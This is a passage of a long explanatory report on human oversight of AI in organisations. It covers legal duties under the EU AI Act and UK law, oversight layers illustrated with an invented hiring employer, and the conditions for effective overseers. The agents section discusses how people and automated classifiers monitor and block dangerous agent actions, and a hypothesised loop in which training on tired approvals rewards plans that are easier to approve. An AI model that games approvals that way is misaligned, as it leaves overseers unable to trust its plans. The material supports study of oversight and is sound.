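# Human oversight of AI in organisations: joining technical checks and moral judgement

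## What human oversight of AI is and what the law asks for

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means watching an AI system while an organisation uses it, and stepping in to reduce the harm it may do. Examples include a radiologist who corrects a computer's mistaken reading of a scan, and an analyst who notices that a hiring tool has begun to reject one group of applicants more often than another. These people, called overseers, have to judge both whether an output is accurate and whether acting on it is right. A model might correctly predict that people who once left work to care for a parent are a little more likely to leave again, but it could still be unfair to reject someone for that.

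People supervised automatic machinery before AI existed, and researchers have spent decades studying how they do it in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws heavily on this history. AI adds difficulties because its outputs are probabilistic, its inner workings are hard to inspect, and its accuracy can decline after installation as conditions diverge from those in its training data (model drift). The provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, usually share the job of managing these difficulties. An employer that has a screening tool built and runs it under its own name can be both, under the legal definition of a provider reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

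### A working definition

Gaube and colleagues say the field lacked a shared idea of what oversight is, and they offer a definition developed from a week-long research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2025. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. These people often work within distributed organisational structures, sometimes with technical help. Gaube and colleagues measure success by the "reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms".

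Here, "deliberate" means that someone has assigned the work, trained people for it and given them a place in the organisation. A recruiter who happens to spot an odd ranking has done something useful, but nobody will spot the next one if she is away. "Distributed" means that several people may share the work. For example, an operator may watch single outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers study behaviour over months. Sharing the work can make responsibility unclear. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down who did what in a hiring case, they found a risk that neither of two formally appointed overseers would clearly be responsible.

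Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, which may be a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. The smallest intervention is to override the system's output in a single case. An overseer can also escalate the case to someone with more authority or other expertise, halt the process, or ask for the system to be retrained. All of this requires an overseer who understands enough to see when to intervene and has the power to do so.

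Human oversight can be "effective" at three levels, each more demanding than the last. At the lowest level, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the second, they detect faulty outputs and decide whether to override them. At the highest, called synergy, the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. Synergy is hard to achieve because the overseer must also leave sound outputs alone, since overriding one by mistake adds an error the machine had not made.

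The word "sufficiently" in the definition allows some risk to remain. Somebody therefore has to decide how much is acceptable and who may be asked to bear it, and measurements of the system cannot settle these questions.

### The task and the layers of oversight around it

Gaube and colleagues separate the task that people do with the AI system from the oversight that surrounds it. Their main example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding in head scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency doctors review what it has flagged, interpret the images and decide on treatment, within the hospital's clinical protocols and computer systems. The risks are a missed bleed, a delayed diagnosis or an unnecessary intervention.

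To oversee this, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. Software records diagnoses and can flag likely mistakes. The hospital sets aside time for review and gives front-line and senior staff a way to reach each other. Overseers gather information, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the results become new information for the next round. For example, a radiologist who finds a false alarm may judge that it endangers the patient and change the report. If similar errors accumulate, the hospital's governance committee may limit the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor.

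The radiologist in this story both uses the tool and oversees it. The framework allows this because it describes roles, and one person may fill several. The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they arise, before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the model, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

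The rest of this report uses an invented employer, with invented figures, to make the layers easier to follow outside medicine. The employer recruits in the European Union and the United Kingdom and has bought a screening model from a provider. Each month the model sorts 1,000 job applications, 600 from people without a career break and 400 from people with one, and recommends which applicants should go forward.

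| Layer | Hospital reading head scans (Gaube and colleagues) | Invented employer |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report | A recruiter reads one application and overrides the recommendation to reject it |
| Systemic | A system designer sees performance drift over many cases and retrains the model | An analyst compares the month's recommendations for the 600 and the 400 |
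| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | A compliance officer stops the screening until applicants have received the notice that the law requires |

The employer needs more than the first layer. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that a Dagstuhl seminar working group on job-matching platforms separated individual risks from aggregate ones, such as long-term discrimination. If the model put forward a much smaller share of the 400 than of the 600, a recruiter reading one file at a time could find every rejection plausible and never see the difference. The two shares could also match exactly while the model misclassifies one applicant's parental leave as a dismissal, and only somebody who opened that file would know.

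Researchers call oversight "socio-technical" because its result depends on people, technology and organisation together, so improving only one of them may achieve nothing. The analyst may be skilled at statistics, but she has nothing to compare if the software does not record which applications mention a break. Even with those records, she needs time to read them and a manager who will act on what she finds. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Such targets discourage overseers from checking the outputs.

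### Effective oversight and meaningful oversight

Oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. It is meaningful when a person understands the decision, can change the outcome and can fairly be held responsible for it.

The second idea owes much to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" in 2018, during a debate about autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that the system's outcomes can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to operate the system at every moment. A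 person who presses "confirm" a thousand times a month may have less control in this sense than a designer who made sure that the system would respond to the right considerations.

In the employer's case, tracking fails if the recruiters believe that caring for a child should not count against an applicant but the model marks applicants down for it. Tracing fails if nobody at the employer or the provider can explain why career breaks affect the ranking, or if the only person who could explain it does not know that anyone uses the model for hiring.

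Effective oversight and meaningful oversight often occur together. Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz, in a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions for the role. On that view, the two ideas are nearly the same. But their claim is about whether a person is well placed to reduce risk, while Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by whether harm in fact goes down. Under that definition, oversight can have one quality without the other. A clerk who holds back every application that a script marks as doubtful, without knowing why, may prevent many wrongful rejections, so his oversight is effective but hardly meaningful. An experienced recruiter with full authority who reads each file with care provides meaningful oversight, but it is not effective against mistakes that show only in the totals,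 and these may be most of the mistakes the model makes.

The definitions of "meaningful" and "effective" oversight vary enough to cause confusion. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, defines both words largely by better outcomes. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and effective oversight as having a tangible, positive effect on them. An organisation that promises "meaningful" oversight should state which sense it means, because evidence that oversight is meaningful in one sense is weak evidence that it is meaningful in the other.

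### Three purposes

The distinction matters because organisations want oversight for several reasons. The most familiar is to reduce errors, including the unfair treatment of whole groups. Another is accountability, so that when a decision goes wrong, someone can explain it and answer for it. The third is respect for the person affected. An applicant who has spent an evening on a covering letter has some claim to be considered by someone who can understand it, or at least to be heard by such a person if she objects. The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg gave the Dagstuhl seminar a longer list that included risk mitigation, accountability, and human agency and autonomy.

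Human overseers introduce mistakes and biases of their own, so a model can make fewer errors without one. If reducing errors were the only aim, there would then be no reason to keep the overseer. An employer might still reasonably keep her for the other two purposes, hearing objections and answering for rejections, but it should be open that this is why she is there.

Accountability can also be corrupted. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technological system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If an organisation names a recruiter as the responsible person when she lacks the time to read the files or the authority to change the result, people who are entitled to an answer still do not get one.

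### The legal duties

The EU's AI Act puts reducing risk first. In the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to do five things:

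- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output too readily
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

The Act's list of duties for deployers is shorter. Article 26(2), in the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, requires them to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Other paragraphs require them to monitor the system, to suspend its use when they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines one, and to tell people when a high-risk system of the kind used in hiring helps to make decisions about them. None of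 these duties specifies a number of hours or a rate of detected errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats the question of when oversight is "effective" under the Act as unsolved.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days beforehand the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment screening, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. For AI covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later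 changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private employer that installs its model in 2026 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have these duties. The Act also exempts systems that perform only a "preparatory task", though Lauber-Rönsberg lists the meaning of this exemption among the open questions.

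Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. The UK kept the article after leaving the EU. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, summarises the rights that came with it: to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

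The UK moved away from this model on 5 February 2026, when it replaced a general prohibition with narrow exceptions by what the solicitor Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes as a more permissive, safeguard-led framework. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is "solely automated" if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. An organisation may now take many significant decisions that way if it informs the people concerned and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which could matter to the employer if its model processes an applicant's account of a break for illness.

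Guidance sets out what counts as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, in March 2026. Consultation on it closed on 29 May, according to the law firm Freeths in *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Under the draft, the reviewer should assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. She must check every decision before the organisation applies it, so spot checks are not enough.

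The invented employer's analyst may prevent more unfairness by comparing the 600 and the 400 each month than the recruiters do, but on the ICO's draft reading this comparison would not count as meaningful involvement in any one rejection. Nor would a recruiter's bulk approval of the model's rejections. Real employers seem to misjudge this often. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" in part of the process (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). Thirty conversations are too few to establish how common the problem is across the economy, but they suggest that an employer can wrongly believe it has a human in charge in the legal sense.

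## Deciding what people will check and whether they can

Before the invented employer appoints anyone to watch its screening model, it has to decide what that person will check, when, and whether the check could prevent any harm. The model might misread one applicant's file, rank people with career breaks lower as a group, or become less accurate as the job market changes. These faults show up in different places, so even a careful person will miss them if she looks in the wrong place.

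Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which an overseer looks for cues that something is wrong until she has enough evidence to step in. The cue has to reach her in time, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is still available and affordable. The employer can check whether these conditions hold for each harm on its list. For example, a recruiter can spot a misread date only if she has the original application next to the model's summary.

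### Where to put the person

Approving each output is the arrangement that can prevent harm to an individual applicant, and the ICO's draft guidance says a person should check every decision if the employer wants to call its human involvement meaningful. This takes a lot of staff time. If each file took six minutes, to use an invented figure, 1,000 applications a month would take 100 hours. Checking each output also misses unequal treatment of groups, which no single file reveals.

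Reviewing a sample takes less time and lets the reviewer examine each file more closely. If the employer draws 50 files at random and spends half an hour on each, the work takes 25 hours. But if the model badly misreads ten of the 1,000 applications each month, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of those ten in only about 40% of months. The reviewer can raise her chances by drawing more files from places where she expects trouble, such as applications with unusual dates, but the sample will then no longer show the overall error rate. Applicants outside the sample get no protection that month, and benefit later only if the reviewer finds a type of error and somebody fixes it.

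Checking aggregate figures catches problems that both kinds of file reading miss. Suppose the model recommends 180 of the 600 applicants without a career break (30%) and 80 of the 400 with one (20%) in a month. At the higher rate, 120 of the 400 would have gone forward, so the gap amounts to 40 people. A random sample of 50 files would typically show about nine recommendations among 30 people without a break and four among 20 with one, a difference that could easily be luck. If both groups had the same underlying chance of being recommended, a gap as large as the one in the full month's figures would arise by luck less than once in a thousand months. The analyst cannot tell from the comparison whether the gap is justified, or which 40 people should have gone forward. The comparison also comes too late for that month's applicants unless the employer holds back the rejections until she has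 finished.

Limits set in advance work even when nobody is paying attention. The employer can allow the model to recommend applicants but never to reject them, or block it from scoring any application whose dates it cannot read. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a system's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not grow automatically with its capability. But limits don't cover what the people who set them failed to foresee. For example, if the employer hides the field where applicants explain a career break, the model may still infer the break from the gap between two jobs.

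Someone with the power to stop the system can contain a harm that is already under way, including one that nobody predicted. But this works only if someone notices the harm, and stopping the system doesn't undo the harm already done. If a compliance officer halts screening on the 20th of the month, applicants the employer rejected on the 3rd stay rejected until someone reopens their files.

The employer therefore needs to combine several measures. It could bar the model from rejecting anyone, have recruiters read every application it would turn down, compare the two groups before any rejection goes out, and let the analyst hold the whole batch. Recruiters would then read up to 740 files a month in the invented case, but these measures don't ensure that they would read them well.

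### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that they often would not. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about disputed risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

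Green begins with evidence that people cannot do what these policies ask. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations do not reliably help, and in some experiments they led people to trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green thinks the problem is structural, because organisations usually adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to pick out its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction themselves.

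Green also argues that requiring checks that do not work makes matters worse, because it reassures people about systems they ought to question. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If scores do change sentences, the court had to decide whether the tool was good enough for that, and relying on judges' discretion left the question undecided. Requiring human checks also shifts blame for failures from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

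Green concludes that public bodies should have to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm should be used in the decision at all, and give evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the document and wait for democratic review and approval. If an algorithm is safe only when people override it often, Green thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

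One reply is that removing the person also removes a safeguard. Green himself cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many erroneous scores. He does not want governments to abandon oversight and leave decisions to machines. Evidence that people override badly on average also does not show that every reviewer is useless. Catching a few severe errors may justify a larger number of needless interventions, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

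Some of his evidence can also be interpreted in more than one way. A judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice has made an error only if the advice was right, and a judge may weigh things that a risk score leaves out. The harsher treatment of Black defendants with equal scores is much harder to defend. Many of his examples also concern predictions about what a person will do, which nobody can check at the time, whereas a recruiter can look at the application to check whether the model misread a date.

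Green's conclusions are also narrower than his title may suggest. He uses "human oversight" only for judgement made when an algorithm produces a particular output, so his evidence does not count against having an analyst compare monthly totals. He leaves open how far better design could help, and notes, for example, that asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion has improved results.

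The burden of proof remains despite these replies, and it applies to companies as well as governments. A private employer has no electorate to approve its plans, but before relying on the model, it can still write down which errors its recruiters are supposed to catch and test whether they catch them. An employer that would refuse to use the model without recruiters cannot justify using it merely because they are present.

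### Agents that act hundreds of times an hour

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, often using other software, without someone directing each step. Suppose the employer gives one access to its recruitment inbox, calendar and applicant database, where it opens files, corrects records, books interviews and writes to applicants. Suppose also that it takes 400 actions an hour. If an overseer needs 30 seconds to check each action, checking an hour of the agent's work takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the employer would need four people to keep up with one agent. A single overseer would have nine seconds per action, which is hardly enough time to find out what she is approving.

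*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends monitoring, reviewing actions in batches, and requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers and deployers can then relax approval as an agent shows it is reliable. This is sensible as long as the agent's record covers the kinds of action that will no longer need approval. For example, booking 5,000 interviews without a mistake shows very little about how well an agent would choose which candidates to reject.

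Software developers already face this problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer, approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its plans. This contrast suggests that people engage more when they are asked about a meaningful piece of work. However, the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most single requests are probably harmless, and users may reject a plan simply because they would like something different.

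Anthropic also ran an experiment in which an outside research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which uses an AI classifier to block risky actions, stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

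The same figures give a rough measure of what a person adds. Human testers refused six commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, a very small gain, at least for this kind of error. But Anthropic was arguing for making the automated check the default in its own product, and the testers had less to lose in a practice environment than on their own projects. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or reach outside the user's environment, so it might pass a polite rejection email to the wrong applicant. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

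In an earlier Anthropic study, the share of sessions in which users let the agent proceed without approving any step rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to 9%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Experienced users seem to approve less and watch more, stepping in when something looks wrong. The copy of the study in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the change may reflect how long users took to adjust their settings. The higher rate of interruption also does not show that users interrupt at the right moments.

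### Can people keep overseeing agents well?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's steps, remembering its plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. The agent produces material faster than she can read it. After many approval requests she stops paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, and over time she may lose the skills she needs to judge the work.

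They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on signals such as user approval. When a tired overseer approves plans that sound fluent and confident, training on her approvals rewards more such plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This happens whenever training treats all approvals as careful ones, even if no developer intends it.

Mitchell and colleagues divide their remedies between the developers who build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Developers could:

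- ask the overseer to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation
- block consequential actions until she has explicitly verified them
- group related actions so that she can review a complete piece of work
- let software check whatever requires no judgement

Deployers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and plant known mistakes to see whether overseers notice them. Overseers who miss the mistakes could be given a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove targets that reward volume, and keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the overseer's role. They warn that measuring how quickly people review and how often they disagree is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes.

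The evidence for these claims is uneven. Research on older forms of automation and Anthropic's experiment both fit with approval fatigue. The argument that agents cause lasting mental decline relies partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay this way is quite different from supervising an agent. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues propose using several remedies together but do not report testing them in combination, and they acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

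Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They welcome these but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface prevents fatigue over a long session. The third is that human oversight will become obsolete as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. They respond that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them.

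Anthropic's results suggest a more practical version of the obsolescence argument, in which automated checks replace people even though agents remain imperfect. This version already looks strong for dangerous computer commands, but it is weaker where people disagree about what counts as harm. Software can block an email to the wrong address, but a person still has to decide whether a three-year absence to care for a parent is a fair reason to prefer another applicant.

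### Approving one action and approving a class

When there are too many approval requests, the usual solution is to approve a whole class of actions at once. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a user who allows every command that starts Python has, in practice, allowed almost any code the agent writes.

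Approving actions in advance saves time, but it also changes the moral decision. When a recruiter approves one rejection, she can ask whether it is fair to that applicant, given the information in his file. If she clicks "don't ask again" on rejection emails to everyone the model scores below 40, she is deciding about people who have not applied yet and whose circumstances she cannot know. She then has to ask whether the rule is fair overall, how many mistakes are tolerable, and who will bear them.

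With the invented figures of 200 rejections a month, 2% of them wrong, approving the rule means accepting about four wrongful rejections every month. That might be defensible if each applicant could easily get a second look. It would be harder to defend if all four regularly came from the 400 people with career breaks. The recruiter cannot find out whether they do from the file in front of her when she clicks. Her sense that this rejection is fair gives her no reason to think the next 200 will be.

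A class also needs a different kind of authority. The employer may trust any recruiter to turn down an applicant, but how the company treats everyone below a certain score is a matter of policy, which the head of recruitment should decide with the figures for both groups available. She can limit the approval to one type of job, exclude applications that mention a career break, and have it expire after a month so that someone must decide again. The agent's freedom should also depend on whether its actions can be undone. Letting it reorder a list that a recruiter will read anyway commits the employer to much less than letting it send rejections.

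### Writing the plan down

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording such choices. Its users first decide which layers of oversight matter and who is responsible for each. They then describe the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation, followed by the oversight's goals and tools, the overseers and the rules they work under. Finally, they set out how overseers will monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene at each layer.

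Gaube and colleagues work through a hiring case that uses recorded video interviews. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Poor sound can cause errors in the transcript, especially when English is not the applicant's first language, and those errors can lower the score. The invented employer can fill in the same details for its own model.

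| Part of the template | Video interviews (Gaube and colleagues) | Invented employer |
|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Poor sound or an unfamiliar accent lowers a suitable applicant's score | A career break lowers a suitable applicant's rank |
| Real-time oversight | A hiring manager gets warnings about sound and transcription errors, and can ignore the score and assess the person herself | A recruiter reads the original application before any rejection, and can override the model |
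| Systemic oversight | A technician watches fairness measures and changes in scores across groups, and can stop the model | An analyst compares the 600 and the 400 before rejections go out, and can hold the batch |
| Compliance oversight | An officer judges whether a reported problem is a fairness issue, and can stop the model and suggest remedies | An officer checks that applicants have received the required notice, and can stop the screening |

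In the video case, the template links a technical fault to an unfair result and gives someone a way to notice it. But the hiring manager who is supposed to look for faults also has to fill posts quickly. The completed form lists limited time and large numbers of applicants as reasons problems may go undetected, yet it sets aside no hours for checking. Overseers are to intervene according to their training and "their own discretion", but the form doesn't state how much transcription error makes a score unusable. The air traffic control case is more specific about what an overseer can do. A controller can accept, modify or override a recommendation, ask a pilot or supervisor to verify it, or temporarily disable part of the system.

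Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four cases, which also included insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped them think through responsibilities and dependencies. They did not test whether organisations that complete it cause less harm. The template also allows users to leave out points they consider irrelevant, so an employer could omit the ones that would embarrass it. A reviewer should check the blanks most closely, along with any box that lists a person but not what she will see, how long she will have and what she can change.

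### When to restrict or drop a use

Sometimes the honest result of this planning is that no available person can do the job. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can become symbolic, creating an illusion of control, and they think that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several agents interact. An organisation should consider restricting or dropping a use if it finds any of the following:

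- Overseers have nothing independent to compare an output with, or they learn of a harm only when it is too late to prevent or repair it.
- The required checks take more hours than the organisation is prepared to pay for.
- The system is acceptable only if people override it often.
- Overseers approve almost everything, take no longer over difficult cases and miss seeded errors.
- Nobody can stop the system without permission from someone whose targets depend on keeping it running.

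Restricting the system makes sense when the problem lies in one part of its use. If recruiters cannot keep up with the agent's 400 actions an hour, the employer can let it book interviews but remove its access to rejection emails. If the model handles career breaks badly, recruiters can assess those 400 applications without it, provided they do not treat the applications as second-class. Dropping the system is better when the problem affects the whole decision, or when the use is wrong in itself. As Green argues, an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to a decision should not be used even with human oversight.

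## Choosing overseers and giving them authority, time and knowledge

If the employer keeps its screening model, it has to turn each box in its oversight plan into a job that somebody can do. Article 26(2) of the AI Act does not specify how much competence, training, authority and support is enough. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) offer a more precise test, which Langer and Sterz summarised in their Dagstuhl talk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, so she needs enough of it for the system she oversees.

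### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone whose options have no effect. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. At the invented employer, a recruiter would have a pseudo-option if the software had already emailed the rejection by the time she could click "override". The employer must let recruiters change a recommendation before it takes effect. It must also let the analyst hold a batch without asking a manager whose hiring figures would suffer.

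An overseer has epistemic access when she knows enough about the situation to act well in it. This includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. A recruiter lacks this access if she sees a score of 34 and a recommendation to reject, but not the application. She also lacks it if she has the application but does not know that the model sometimes mistakes parental leave for a dismissal. She does not need perfect knowledge or a degree in statistics, but the employer should give her the original documents, a list of the model's known faults, training that includes real examples of its mistakes, and a screen that makes this material easy to use.

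Self-control means an overseer can choose any course of action open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion or the job itself can take this away. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. A recruiter in her sixth hour of reviewing rejections may be in a similar state. Anthropic's testers also refused the dangerous command less often late in a session. The employer therefore has to provide breaks, shorter sessions and other work in between, and let people stop when they notice they are no longer paying attention.

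An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the system's risks while giving proper weight to the interests of its users and others. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for people of colour. He has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. A more ordinary problem arises when a manager must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, she cannot fully do both jobs. An employer cannot make anyone have good intentions, but it can explain the role's purpose and avoid giving the role to people whose other duties conflict with it.

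The AI Act covers the last condition, fitting intentions, least well. Sterz and colleagues match the Act's requirements to causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but find little direct equivalent to fitting intentions because the law is concerned with what people do. An employer could therefore appoint a trained recruiter with full authority, satisfy the wording of Article 26(2), and still have an overseer with good reasons not to intervene.

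### Responsibility, and a recruiter with a speed bonus

Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible. They draw on existing philosophical accounts, most of which ask whether a person could affect the outcome, knew enough about what she was doing and acted autonomously. A person can be responsible without good intentions. The racist admissions officer is fully responsible for the unfair rejections, but he is useless as a safeguard against them because he means to do harm, so effective oversight also requires fitting intentions.

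Suppose the employer pays a recruiter a bonus for every file she closes. She is allowed to override the model, knows it handles parental leave poorly, and is alert. Checking a doubtful date would take five minutes and cost her part of the bonus, so she usually accepts the model's rejection. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she is responsible but ineffective. They distinguish unattractive options from pseudo-options, and checking remains a real option even though she would lose some money by doing it.

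Their definition seems too lenient in this case, though. If she never opened the file, she did not know that this applicant had been on parental leave, so on that definition she lacked epistemic access and was not responsible for this rejection. It would be better to hold her responsible for deciding not to look, since she knew that looking might matter and could have done so.

The answer changes if the employer would dismiss her for closing fewer than 50 files an hour. She could then check any one file properly, but not all of them, and much of the responsibility moves to the manager who set the quota. Under the definition, several people can be responsible for the same risk if each had the power, knowledge and self-control to deal with it. Asking the recruiter to care more would do little good while the quota or the bonus remains.

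### How many hours the work takes

An employer can impose such a quota without meaning to. If it sets aside 20 hours a month for 1,000 applications, its recruiters have 72 seconds for each one. In that time a recruiter might read the model's summary and skim the CV, but is unlikely to compare dates across two documents, work out why the applicant left a job and decide whether that should count against them.

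Recruiters would need about 83 hours to read 1,000 applications at five minutes each, slightly less than the six minutes assumed earlier. They could read only 240 in the original 20 hours. If the model recommends 260 applicants and recruiters read only the other 740 applications, they still need almost 62 hours.

The employer could also divide its 20 hours unevenly. If recruiters gave 900 simple files 30 seconds each, they would have seven and a half minutes for each of the remaining 100. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could help to select outputs for review, for example by identifying applicants whom the AI system had obviously evaluated fairly. Dividing the time this way would probably catch more errors than giving every file 72 seconds, if the selection is good. But recruiters will tend to miss errors in files wrongly treated as simple, and 30 seconds is a doubtful basis for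 claiming that a person meaningfully considered each of the 900.

Reviewing also takes more time than the reading alone. If 50 files each need another 20 minutes for a second opinion or a written explanation, that adds nearly 17 hours. If nobody reviews files for more than two hours a day, two people working 20 days a month can supply 80 hours, which is less than the reading alone requires. The employer should subtract all this time from the time it expected the model to save.

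### Blame without control

An overseer who lacks the time, information or authority to do the job may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) illustrates this with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

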